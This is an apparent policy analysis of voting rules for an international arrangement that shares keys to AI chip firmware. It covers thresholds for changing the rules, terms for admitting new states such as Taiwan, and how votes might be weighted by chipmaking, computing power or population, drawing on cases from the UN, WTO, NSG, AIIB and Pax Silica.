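A two-thirds requirement is not always enough. Suppose that 11 of 16 states expect to oppose 99% of proposals and the other five expect to support 99%. The 11 cautious states would like to raise the ordinary threshold from nine votes to 11, and they have just enough votes to do it. (Barberà and Jackson's own example has the probabilities the other way round, so that the 11 want to lower the threshold.)

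They also describe a real case in which changing a voting rule took fewer votes than meeting it. Until 2000, California required two-thirds of voters to approve certain school bonds and taxes, but a ballot proposition could change that requirement with a simple majority. Proposition 39 lowered it to 55% and passed with 53.4% of the vote. A split key has the same defect if holders of 60 votes' worth of shares can make a change for which the treaty requires 75 votes.

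The five-voter example is weaker evidence for a separate threshold than it looks. Voters 1 to 3 would win 68.0% of the time under the two-vote rule and 67.8% under the three-vote rule, and no government would reopen a treaty over 0.2 percentage points. A key arrangement should also never let two members out of five sign, because two separate pairs could then issue contradictory updates. Barberà and Jackson show that if the group excludes rules below a simple majority, at least one self-stable rule always exists, even without a separate threshold. However, which rule is stable depends on what the members expect, so a rule can stop being stable as their interests change. A separate threshold keeps the voting rule in place when this happens, which is a stronger reason to have one.

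### Members with unequal votes

Barberà and Jackson assume that every voter has one vote, and they name the IMF and the Council of the European Union as bodies their results don't cover. They also assume a fixed set of voters, so their model doesn't cover admitting new ones.

Gafni extends the analysis to weighted votes and asks which rules would survive regardless of what members expect of future proposals. Gafni assumes that members share the same expectations and keep the existing rule if they are indifferent. When a rule governs its own replacement, only three kinds survive: one member decides everything, any two of three members decide, or one member has a veto and needs a single partner to pass anything. Gafni reports that Azrieli and Kim found the same class of rules in 2016 using a different model. Few states would sign an agreement that used any of these rules.

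Setting a higher threshold for rule changes helps, but it doesn't make the example scheme safe for everyone. Suppose the members expect B to oppose every future proposal. They expect A and C alone to support a fifth of the proposals, A and D another fifth, A and E another fifth, and C, D and E the remaining two-fifths. None of these groups has 60 votes, so every proposal fails. B always gets its way, while each of the others gets its way only 40% of the time.

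A, C, D and E could instead take away B's votes, give A two votes and C, D and E one each, and require three votes out of five. Every proposal would then pass, and each of the four would get its way 60% of the time. Together they hold 80 of the old votes, so the 75-vote rule doesn't protect B. In this model, only B is exposed in this way. Every other group with 75 votes includes both A and B. These two already win whenever they agree, so no new rule could make both better off.

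Requiring 75 votes for everything would not solve the problem. Suppose that A forms one bloc, B and E a second, and C and D a third, and that each proposal has the support of two blocs, with every pair equally likely. Any two blocs together have 60 or 70 votes. Under a 75-vote rule, nothing would pass, so each bloc would get its way only on the third of proposals it opposes. Under a 60-vote rule, everything would pass, and each bloc would get its way on the two-thirds it supports, so all five members would vote to lower the threshold. Gafni proves that a rule with this weakness can fail even if changing it requires unanimity.

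These results treat all decisions as equally important, but a state would care far more about a rule that shut down its data centres than about a hundred routine patches. In Gafni's basic model, voters also look only one step ahead. But C, D and E might keep B in the group for fear that A would turn on one of them next. Gafni tested this by computer on all 1,683 weighted majority rules for five voters, assuming each voter was equally likely to support or oppose a proposal. Some rules that short-sighted voters would abandon became stable when voters considered what might follow.

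### Choosing a threshold

The table shows how different requirements for rule changes would work in the example scheme, assuming that the chips can enforce them.

| Requirement | Smallest groups that can change the rules | Who can block alone |
|---|---|---|
| 60 votes | A and B; A and any two of C, D and E; B, C, D and E | nobody |
| 75 votes | A, B and C; A, B and D; A, C, D and E | A |
| 75 votes and four members | A and any three others | A |
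| Unanimity | all five | everyone |

Using the signing threshold for both purposes would let A and B remove the other three members. They could also gain control by admitting an ally, F. If F joined with 60 votes, A, B and F would together hold 120 of 160 votes, or 75%.

Raising the threshold gives more members a veto. At a threshold of 75, only A can block a change alone. At 81, B can too, which would protect it from the other four. At 86, C and D also gain vetoes, and at 91 E does, so any change requires unanimity.

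A second count, by members, protects the smaller states without giving each of them a veto. Requiring three of the five members would add nothing, because no two members have 75 votes between them. If the rule requires four, A still has to agree, and any two of the others can block a change, whatever their weights. Counting by members would also give A a reason to sponsor small allies as new members, since each would count as much as B.

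The members could also require both the old and the new set of holders to approve a change, as TUF does for its root keys. This protects newcomers but does little for a member being expelled. If A, C, D and E vote to expel B, they are the entire new set and approve the change a second time.

Unanimity gives every member the strongest protection, but it becomes less workable as the group grows. If each member independently agrees to nine changes in ten, a group of five will pass 59% of them and a group of 15 only 21%. Under unanimity, the list could also never be changed again if one member lost its signing key.

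For a small group, the best threshold for changing the majority rule seems to be somewhat higher than the one for signing, provided the chips enforce it. Deciding which members need a veto is the difficult part. In the example scheme, the choice between 75 and 81 matters more to B than a few extra votes would.

### Enlarging the UN Security Council

Two-thirds of the members of the General Assembly must adopt any amendment to the United Nations Charter under Article 108 (United Nations, 1966). Two-thirds of the member states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must then ratify it through their own constitutional procedures. Each of the five can therefore block any amendment, just as it can veto the Council's substantive decisions.

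The UN grew from 51 members in 1945 to 114 by 1965, as President Lyndon Johnson noted in a message printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *United Nations Charter Amendments* (1965). African and Asian states went from less than a third of the members to more than half. In December 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from 11 seats to 15 and to raise the votes needed for a decision from seven to nine. The vote was 97 to 11, with four abstentions, according to a United Nations table of resolutions.

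Of the permanent members, only China voted in favour. The Soviet Union and France voted against, and the United States and Britain abstained. Yet all five ratified the amendment within 21 months. According to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter*, the Soviet Union was the first of the five to ratify, in February 1965. The United States was the last, on 31 August, and the amendment took effect that day.

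One reason the founders could accept the change, given in Johnson's message, is that it left their seats and vetoes alone. Each permanent member's share of the votes fell from one in 11 to one in 15, and when the five agreed, they now needed four other votes instead of two. But their power to block did not depend on their share of the votes, so they could safely give up some of that share. The two later amendments listed in the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109* did not change the veto either.

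In the example scheme, if the thresholds stay at the same percentages, A can block rule changes only while it has more than 25% of the votes. With 40 votes, A would lose this veto once the total reached 160, which would happen if three newcomers joined with 20 votes each. A might accept the first two and refuse the third, or demand a higher threshold in return for admitting the third, such as the 85% that the IMF requires for its most important changes. Granting A a veto by name would make admissions easier, but A would then keep it however small its role in AI became.

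The Security Council is only one case, and pressure from the new majority may have mattered as much as the guarantee to the founders. The case also shows that a chip can't check whether a government's own legislature has approved a change. Treaty ratification takes months, but an official with access to a signing key can approve a new list in seconds. A delay before each list takes effect would give legislatures time to object.

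The other question is who speaks for a state. The Republic of China, based in Taiwan, held China's seat in 1965 and ratified the amendment on 2 August. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and Hungary replied that only the People's Republic could act for China and that the ratification had no legal force. The dispute did little harm, because the People's Republic had said it would not object to the amendment. A chip would treat whichever government held China's signing key as China, whatever the other members thought.

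### How far should the rules protect the founders?

Making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules is called *entrenchment*. The best argument for it is that there may be no agreement without it. A state whose companies make AI chips already has some control over the chips' firmware, which it gives up when it joins. If the other members could cut its votes a year later, it would have given up a secure position for votes it might not keep. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, but they allow that a state might accept a supermajority system without one if it is unsure whether it would be the member the others want to restrain.

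Entrenchment also makes it harder for newcomers to take control of the key. Once A has admitted three states with 20 votes each, the new states and B, C, D and E together hold 120 of the 160 votes, enough to rewrite every rule without A. A founder that expects this will keep new states out, including chip producers that the group needs. Protecting founders can therefore make the group more open to new members, as long as the protection remains in place after each admission.

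The argument against entrenchment is that it preserves the founders' weights after computing power has shifted, and lets A demand concessions in return for agreeing to any correction. Entrenchment is also easier to add than to remove. A group that starts with a single threshold of 60 votes can raise the threshold for rule changes to 75 with 60 votes, but needs 75 votes to lower it again. This favours starting with the lower of two plausible thresholds, although the founders with the most to lose are likely to insist on the higher one.

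Another way to reassure founders is to limit what the votes can do. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might accept having no veto if their chips could always fall back on a baseline ruleset that permits most uses. They doubt this would satisfy a major state, since the baseline would probably exclude frontier research. They also expect the fallback to be very hard to build at first.

Members who can't change an entrenched rule may go around it. Gafni cites the Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, which required all 13 states to agree to any amendment. The constitution that replaced them needed the agreement of only nine. Members of a shared key arrangement could do something similar by putting a new list in newly made chips and letting the old ones wear out. If A makes no chips of its own, its veto would lose most of its value within several years. If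 A makes most of them, the other members can't get around its veto this way, and the veto could last as long as A's lead in production.

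## On what terms do existing members let a new state in?

Existing members will usually admit a new state unless its votes could hurt them, in which case they hesitate even if they want what it brings. Members have to agree on which governments may apply, who votes on an application, what the applicant must do first, how many votes it gets, and whose voting share shrinks as a result. A treaty can settle each of these separately.

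### What 20 new votes do to the others

In the earlier example, F joins with 20 new votes, which brings the total to 120 and gives F a sixth of the votes. The members could give F the same share by keeping the total at 100 and handing over some of their own votes. The table shows each member's percentage of the total.

| Member | Before | F gets 20 new votes | All five give up an equal number | A alone gives up votes |
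|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 23.3 |
| B | 20 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 20 |
| C | 15 | 12.5 | 11.7 | 15 |
| D | 15 | 12.5 | 11.7 | 15 |
| E | 10 | 8.3 | 6.7 | 10 |
| F | – | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

If every member gives F the same number of votes, E loses a third of its votes and A only a twelfth. If only A gives up votes, it loses its veto over rule changes, which requires more than 25% of the total. If F instead receives newly issued votes, every member's share falls by the same proportion, and no member has to give up any votes.

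The effect on A's veto then depends on whether the treaty sets the rule-change threshold as a percentage or as a fixed number of votes. If it is 75%, now 90 of the 120 votes, A keeps its veto until newcomers together hold 60 votes. If it is fixed at 75 votes, the other five members, who hold 80, can change any rule without A from the day F joins. They could do so even if F had only 15 votes.

Leaving the signing threshold at 60 votes would be worse. A and B would hold 60 of the 120 votes and C, D, E and F the other 60, so the two groups could each sign firmware that contradicts the other's. The members therefore need to raise both thresholds, to 72 and 90, in the same step that admits F.

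Even with the right thresholds, some members lose more influence than the table shows. Before F joined, A and B could sign an ordinary update by themselves, but now they need a third member. E loses even more, as measured by how often it is decisive, meaning that its vote turns a failing proposal into a passing one. Before F joined, the other four members could divide into supporters and opponents in 16 ways, and E was decisive in three of them. Now there are 32 ways, and E is decisive in two. E's share of the votes has fallen by a sixth, but the proportion of cases in which it is decisive has fallen by two-thirds.

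F also votes on who joins next. Blocking a rule change now takes more than 30 votes, so F can block one with the help of B, C or D. If F is a chip producer, it may not want to let in a competitor.

### How Luxembourg gained from dilution

Dilution can also make a small member more powerful. In the original six-member Council of the European Economic Community, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. Passing a proposal from the European Commission took 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could be decisive only if the other supporters had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because every other member had an even number.

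Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973. The four largest states then had ten votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands five, Denmark and Ireland three, and Luxembourg two. A proposal needed 41 of the 58 votes to pass. Luxembourg's share fell from 5.9% to 3.4%, yet its vote was now decisive whenever the other supporters had exactly 40 votes, for instance when only the four largest states were in favour.

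Luxembourg had previously had some influence, which came from a rule on the number of supporting states rather than from its voting weight. When a decision did not start from a Commission proposal, the 12 votes had to come from at least four states, so France, West Germany and Italy needed a fourth supporter, which could be Luxembourg.

A member's percentage of the vote is therefore a poor guide to how much influence it will lose when a new state joins. Six members can form only 64 combinations, so each government could list them all for every weight F might receive before agreeing to one.

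### Why members refuse entrants they would gain from

A new member votes on later newcomers and later rules. In *Voting for Voters*, Barberà, Maschler and Shalev (2001) study a club that elects new members over a fixed number of rounds, where one member's vote is enough to admit a candidate. They show that a member may put off voting for a friend, because the friend could then admit its own friends in later rounds, and some of them may be the first member's enemies. The member can safely vote for its friend in the last round, since no more elections follow. A member can also gain by admitting an enemy, if that changes whom the others will admit later.

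*Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2012) gives a more general result. In its model, the current members choose whether to move to a new arrangement, and whoever holds power under it chooses whether to move again. Members who care enough about the future will often reject a change that would itself benefit them, because of the further changes it would lead to. A ruling elite might prefer a constitutional monarchy to an absolute one, but keep the absolute one because a constitutional monarchy would soon become a democracy.

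To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the arrangement is worth 1 a year to A now and would be worth 1.2 with F in it, because F's chips would come under the rules. Suppose also that the rule-change threshold stays at 75 votes and that, a year after F joins, the other five members use their 80 votes to rewrite the rules against A, leaving the arrangement worth only 0.7 a year to A from then on. Over ten years, A gets 10 by refusing F and 7.5 by admitting it. If the arrangement lasts indefinitely, A should admit F only if it values a benefit next year at less than 40% of the same benefit this year.

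F could promise never to vote against A, but nothing on the chips would enforce this. If the list that admits F also raised the threshold to 90 votes, A would keep its veto and gain 0.2 a year. In Acemoglu and colleagues' terms, A can accept the new arrangement once it is stable.

Both models assume that members correctly predict one another's votes, which governments often fail to do. But at least one newcomer has clearly used its vote on a later applicant. Georgia joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2000, while Russia was still negotiating to enter. Because the WTO in practice admits members by consensus, Georgia could block Russia despite accounting for a tiny part of world trade. It held up Russia's entry until the two countries agreed in November 2011 on how to monitor trade through Georgia's breakaway regions.

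### When every member has to agree

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates its members' controls on nuclear exports, also admits states by consensus. India applied in May 2016. At a meeting in Seoul that June, China argued that the group should first agree how to treat applicants that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India has never signed it, but signing is only one of the factors that members consider, so India could argue that the rules did not exclude it. It still could not join without China's consent.

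India already had much of the practical benefit of membership, because in 2008 the group had exempted it from a rule that prevented most civilian nuclear trade with it. Membership would have added a vote and, because of the consensus rule, a veto. Pakistan applied in the same month as India, and each had reason to fear that the other would enter first and veto its admission. Members of a chip arrangement could treat a state as the group treated India, letting it buy governed chips long before they gave it a key.

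The WTO has the same consensus practice but admits many more applicants, partly because its members can negotiate concessions in return for admission. An applicant bargains over tariffs with every member that asks, and a working party reviews its trade laws. China's negotiations took 15 years. The treaty allows two-thirds of the members to approve the terms if consensus fails. A member that still objects can decline to apply WTO rules between itself and the newcomer, so it has less reason to block the accession. A shared key arrangement could not easily offer this option, because an update that the group signs works on every member's chips.

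It is harder to decide what a chip-producing state such as F should do before entry. F would have to put the members' verification keys in its new chips, declare the chips it had already made, and accept inspections. If F takes these steps before it has any votes, its new chips will already be under the others' control when A decides whether to sign the list that admits it. If F gets its votes first, it can delay these steps and, with one partner, block any change to its weight.

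The members could instead give F five votes each time it converts another quarter of its production. That would take four new lists, and A could refuse to sign the second list after F had converted half its production, so F would want the members to sign all four at the start. But the version numbers have to run in sequence, so any other change of membership in between would make the remaining lists unusable.

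### Who may apply, and the case of Taiwan

A treaty open only to states would raise the question of whether Taiwan is one. Most governments do not recognise it as a state, and China claims it as part of its territory. But TSMC, the company that dominates advanced chipmaking, is Taiwanese. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* calls Taiwan perhaps the most indispensable partner in the US effort to secure AI supply chains.

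The WTO can admit a member without deciding whether it is a state, because its founding agreement allows any state or "separate customs territory" with full autonomy over its external trade to join. Taiwan applied to the WTO's predecessor in 1990 as the customs territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu. Members agreed in 1992 that China should enter first. They approved China's entry in November 2001 and Taiwan's the next day.

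The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a development bank whose founding China led, has a stricter rule. If an applicant is not responsible for its own international relations, the member that is responsible must submit the application or agree to it. Hong Kong joined this way. The bank's president said in 2016 that Taiwan would have to apply through China's finance ministry, and Taiwan refused.

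A shared key arrangement could adapt the WTO's wording and admit any government that controls chip production and exports in its own territory. Taiwan would clearly qualify. China might accept this if it entered first or at the same time as Taiwan, as it did at the WTO. This would be a larger concession than the one China made there, because Taiwan would have a vote on firmware that runs in Chinese data centres. A WTO member has no comparable power over another member's computers.

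If the members left Taiwan out, its factories would still have to build chips that carried the members' keys, so the members would depend on a producer with no say in the rules. Taiwan could join a bloc that shares one entry on the list, but only if the other governments in the bloc were willing to take on its dispute with China.

### Pax Silica and entry by invitation

The largest group of governments concerned with AI supply chains is Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025. It covers minerals, energy, chip manufacturing and data centres, but its members hold no keys to any chips. Seven states signed at the start, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

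| Signed | Members |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
| January to May 2026 | Finland, India, Norway, Philippines, Qatar, Sweden, United Arab Emirates |
| June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama, Paraguay, Portugal |
| July 2026 | Italy |

These total 26 states and the European Union, although published counts and dates differ slightly. ITIF counted 25 signatories in August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) confirms that the Commission signed on behalf of the EU, so a member need not be a state.

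*The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published in full by the Australian Department of Industry, contains no conditions of entry, no admission procedure, and no provision for voting. CEPA, a Washington think tank, complained that the criteria for taking part remained unclear.

In practice, the United States invites new members to Pax Silica. India was not at the launch, but the US ambassador announced in January 2026 that it would receive an invitation, and it signed in February (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of the initiative, said Norway was chosen for its sovereign wealth fund and its minerals (Banjo, *US to announce Norway's inclusion in Pax Silica group*, 2026). By June there were 24 members, and Helberg told a reporter that the coalition would keep growing in a way that "makes sense for the group" (Prokerala,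 *AI security*, 2026).

India waited about ten weeks to enter Pax Silica, while its application to the Nuclear Suppliers Group stalled. Pax Silica was easier to join because its members give up very little by admitting a new state. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the declaration as a non-binding statement of intent, so a new signatory takes no votes from the others and can't block anything. The group's rapid growth is therefore weak evidence about how quickly states would share control of a signing key.

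Taiwan has still not signed the declaration, though it endorsed the principles in a January 2026 joint statement with the United States. *Lai* (Lin, 2026) quotes Helberg as saying that a decision on signing would come "at a later point in time". Taiwan attended the group's summit that June as a non-signatory, according to CNA's *美主導矽盛世倡議成員增至24個 聚焦AI供應鏈安全* (2026). This lets Taiwan cooperate without anyone having to decide its status. An arrangement with keys would not allow this, because a government either appears on the chip's list or does not.

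On 15 November 2026, ten of the members took on further commitments by signing the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI technology and infrastructure. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that they proposed five working groups but left open how to carry out their commitments. *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (박, 2026) reports that Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign the following week. A chip arrangement could grow similarly, with a wide circle of states that consult one another and a narrower one that holds keys. The hard bargaining would then be over entry to the narrower circle.

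### Setting votes aside for later members

Founders can limit how much new members dilute their votes by agreeing on the amount in advance. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank's founding treaty did this by creating a million shares and assigning all but 18,486 of them to named countries. The remaining shares carried no votes until somebody bought them. Each founding member also received 600 extra votes that later entrants do not get.

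The bank can admit a member if a majority of its governors, holding a majority of the votes, approve. China has slightly more than a quarter of the votes, so it can't block an admission alone. Creating more shares requires two-thirds of the governors and three-quarters of the votes, which gives China a veto. A small country can therefore enter without China's support, but a large one such as Japan would probably need more shares than the bank held in reserve.

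The founders of the example scheme could copy this. They might set aside 20 votes, let holders of 60 votes admit states from this reserve, and keep the 75% requirement for everything else. The chip would accept a list signed by holders of 60 votes if the list left existing members' votes unchanged, added no more than 20 votes, and raised the thresholds in proportion. A would know in advance that admissions from the reserve could never reduce its share below a third. Even if B, C, D and E admitted an ally with all 20 reserved votes, the five would have only 80 of the 90 votes needed to change the rules.

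B and E would be less safe. A, C and D have 70 votes, five short of the 75 needed to change the rules. If they could admit an ally with 20 votes, the four would have 90 of 120, exactly enough to change the rules without B and E. A reserve of 19 votes would prevent this, since the four would then have 89 of 119 and still need 90. Requiring 75 votes for every admission would also prevent it, but A could then block any admission.

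### A draft with equity for sale

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a January 2026 Forethought note by the philosopher William MacAskill, contains unusually specific terms of entry. It proposes an organisation to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Votes in the organisation would govern the project, including its choice of contractors and when to release its models, but not the firmware on anyone's chips.

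Some of the plan's safeguards still resemble a shared key. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted AI models, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. All the founders would also have access to kill switches in the project's data centres. MacAskill presents the plan as unfinished and expects many of its details to be wrong.

The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries important to chip production: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of this group to make it easier for China to join later, but would let Taiwan buy in afterwards. Other states and large companies could join by investing and accepting the rules.

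Members' votes would be based on their ownership shares in the project. The United States would have 52%, and the other eight founders would have 15% between them. States outside the project that stopped training frontier models would share 10%. Later entrants could buy the remaining 23% in stages, which would help pay for successive training runs. Companies could buy shares but would not get votes. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which limited the votes that newcomers could hold.

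Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The United States could block any major decision, and so could any four of the other founders, although four of them would typically own only about 7.5% of the equity.

Later entrants would have much less power than the founders. If they bought all 23%, and the states in good standing could vote their 10%, the two groups would have 33% together, leaving the founders with 67%, just over two-thirds. A later entrant could buy influence and a share of the profits, but it could block a major decision only with the support of some founders. China might find this hard to accept, even though MacAskill wants to encourage it to join.

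In the first years, nobody would yet have bought the 23%, and the draft does not specify whether unsold equity counts towards the total. If it doesn't, the United States would start with far more than 52% of the votes.

| Who can vote | Voting equity, as % of all equity | US share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% |
| Founders, and states that have bought 11% | 78 | 66.7% |
| Founders, and states that have bought all 23% | 90 | 57.8% |
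| All of these, and the states in good standing | 100 | 52.0% |

Until other states had bought more than 11%, the United States could meet the two-thirds requirement alone. This could continue indefinitely if companies bought most of what was for sale. Only the second condition, the agreement of six founders, would then restrain the United States. MacAskill's main proposal includes that condition, but the draft treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes. Because amending the treaty is also a major decision, the draft would let the United States amend it alone for as long as it held two-thirds of the votes.

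The draft also lets in any state that is willing to invest and obey the rules unless a large majority objects, because keeping such a state out would be a major decision. This reverses the usual burden in an accession. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, for example, one objection keeps an applicant out. The draft's rule would help a new chip producer, since no single founder could demand concessions in return for its consent.

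The founders of a shared key arrangement could write the same presumption into their treaty, but the chips would not enforce it, because a chip cannot treat silence as approval. If A refused to sign the new list, it would break the treaty, but F would still have no votes. To prevent this, the founders could agree in advance to require fewer votes to admit a state that meets the conditions, but the chips would then have to guard against the kind of two-step takeover that threatened B and E.

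## What should a state's weight measure as chip production and computing power move?

Founders could base a state's voting weight on its chip production, computing power, or population. Production shows which states could supply chips without the group's keys, and computing power shows which states the rules would restrict most. Counting population, or giving every state an equal vote, would let countries that have no chips but could still be harmed by AI have a say. These measures favour different states, and some of the figures go out of date within a year.

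### Chips made on a state's territory

The simplest measure of production is a state's share of the world's capacity to make advanced chips. TrendForce, a market research firm, put Taiwan's share at 66% for 2024, followed by South Korea with 11%, the United States with 10% and China with 9%. Taiwan's share was 71% in 2021 (TrendForce, 2025).

Forecasts for 2030 have changed quickly. In March 2025, TrendForce expected the United States to have 22% of advanced-node chip capacity in 2030. By December, it expected 28% for the United States and about 55% for Taiwan, according to SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025).

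Much of the American growth comes from TSMC's factories in Arizona. TSMC has finished building the second one and expects it to start production in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned, according to a report on the company's October 2026 earnings call (张 2026, *台积电法说会*). TSMC is also considering Texas, but over the next few years it plans 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and only five or six abroad.

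Those Arizona factories are in the United States but belong to a Taiwanese company. If the treaty counts production by territory, the votes for their output go to the United States. If it counts by company headquarters, the votes stay with Taiwan. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, make the same distinction across 137 parts of the AI supply chain. Companies based in Switzerland supply nine of these parts, but only one takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one, while four take place in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov caution that neither link proves that a government controls the activity.

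### Chip design and scarce parts

If weights depended on where chips are designed, the United States would have nearly all the votes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Nvidia's 2026 output has the computing power of 23 million of its older H100 chips, and that the output of Huawei, China's leading designer, has the power of 880,000. That is a split of 96% to 4% between the two companies, before counting the chips that Google and Amazon design.

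Huawei's output is growing fast, from 800,000 chips in 2025 to an estimated 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia's chip count is growing more slowly, but its chips are improving so quickly that its lead in total computing power is widening. Even with deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei, the Council on Foreign Relations forecast that Huawei's total computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. If votes were based on computing power, China could therefore lose votes even if it doubled its chip production.

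States that supply a scarce part have a different kind of power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks three such parts: advanced wafers, the packaging that joins a chip to its memory, and high-bandwidth memory, which feeds the chip data. Memory limits Huawei's output in 2026. Epoch AI forecasts that if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Further up the supply chain, only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits. Forethought's proposal for an AGI project makes four such countries founders because their place in the supply chain gives them "hard power".

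A supplier's power to stop chip production is hard to convert into a number of votes. Market shares for individual parts are poorly documented. *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization*, an anonymous and undated web page, credits two South Korean companies with roughly 80% of high-bandwidth memory and Japan with 70% of photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals used in printing circuits. Even with reliable figures, it would be unclear how many votes a Dutch monopoly on a machine deserves compared with 70% of a chemical, because either supplier can stop production if chipmakers need both.

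Memory can also become less scarce. Huawei planned to use slower, more plentiful memory in about half of its 2026 chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028.

### Computing power by location, owner or user

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026 that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The American share is similar when counted by owner. Five American companies held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

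The choice matters more to states that host other countries' chips. Suppose an American company owns a data centre in Abu Dhabi and rents it to a French AI developer. The votes could go to the United Arab Emirates, which can cut off the power; to the United States, which can give the company orders; or to France, whose developer trains the model. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a system's location does not necessarily determine who uses it. Ownership does not determine this either, since Epoch AI notes that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. Location is probably the best of the three measures for a treaty, because inspectors can visit a data centre.

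Reliable totals for the Gulf states are scarce. All countries other than the United States and China together received about 18% of the computing power, so the Gulf's share must be smaller than that. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that in 2031 China will have about 15%, Europe 5%, and all other countries outside the United States 11%. The Gulf states have energy and capital, and Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, remained optimistic about them in April. Epoch AI warned that month that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

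Any count of installed chips soon goes out of date. The computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Stanford HAI (2026) put the world's total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, which is less than Nvidia's estimated output for 2026 alone. If a state with 10% of that total bought no chips for a year, its share would fall to about 4%.

### Three measures, three different winners

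Suppose Taiwan, the United States, South Korea and China form a group with the example scheme's thresholds of 60% of the votes to sign an ordinary update and 75% to change the rules. The table gives each state's percentage of the group's total, using TrendForce's capacity figures for 2024, Epoch AI's figures for computing power by location since 2022, and rounded populations for 2025. Epoch AI's summary has no separate figures for Taiwan and South Korea, so the table assumes each has 2% of the world's computing power.

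| Member | Advanced chipmaking | Computing power | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 68.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| United States | 10.4 | 83.7 | 18.9 |
| South Korea | 11.5 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| China | 9.4 | 11.6 | 77.0 |
| Can block any decision alone | Taiwan | United States | China |
| Can sign ordinary updates alone | Taiwan | United States | China |

Under every measure, one state has far more than a blocking share and can sign firmware alone, which defeats the purpose of sharing the key. The United States and China could each change the rules alone under the measures that favour them. These results depend only partly on the assumption about Taiwan and South Korea. If Taiwan and South Korea had all 18% of the computing power outside the United States and China, the United States would have 72% of the votes and would need a partner to change the rules, but it could still sign updates alone.

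One remedy is to base votes on the square root of each state's figure, which narrows the gaps. For computing power, the United States would then have 58.6% of the votes and China 21.8%. The United States could still block everything but would need a partner to sign an update.

Equal votes would give each of the four states 25%. Any three could sign an update or change the rules, and no single state could block either. But the United States would probably not accept the same weight as a country with a small fraction of its computing power. Equal shares and population are more likely to determine a small part of the total weight. Forethought's proposal sets aside 5% of the equity for states in good standing to share equally, and another 5% for them to share by population. If 180 states qualified, each would get less than 0.03% of the equity from the equal part.

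### How the coefficients decide the result

The members could instead combine two measures, as the IMF's quota formula combines several. A state's weight would be *a* times its percentage of chipmaking plus (1 − *a*) times its percentage of computing power, where *a* is between 0 and 1. The next table applies this formula to the same four states.

| Coefficient on chipmaking | United States | Taiwan | China | South Korea | Can block an update alone | Can block a rule change alone |
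|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 61.7 | 22.3 | 11.0 | 5.1 | United States | United States |
| 0.50 | 47.1 | 35.5 | 10.5 | 6.9 | United States | United States, Taiwan |
| 0.58 | 41.2 | 40.9 | 10.3 | 7.6 | United States, Taiwan | United States, Taiwan |
| 0.70 | 32.4 | 48.8 | 10.1 | 8.7 | Taiwan | United States, Taiwan |

With a coefficient of 0.30, the United States can still sign updates alone. It loses that ability at 0.50, and Taiwan gains a veto over rule changes. At 0.70, Taiwan can block any update and the United States no longer can. The data don't favour 0.50 over 0.58 or 0.70, so negotiators would probably decide who should have a veto and then look for a coefficient that produced it.

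China has 10% to 11% in every row, so it would gain little by arguing over this coefficient. It would gain more by asking for population to count. If population made up 22% of the formula, with the rest divided equally between chipmaking and computing power, China would have 25.1% of the votes, just enough to block a rule change. The United States and Taiwan could still block one too.

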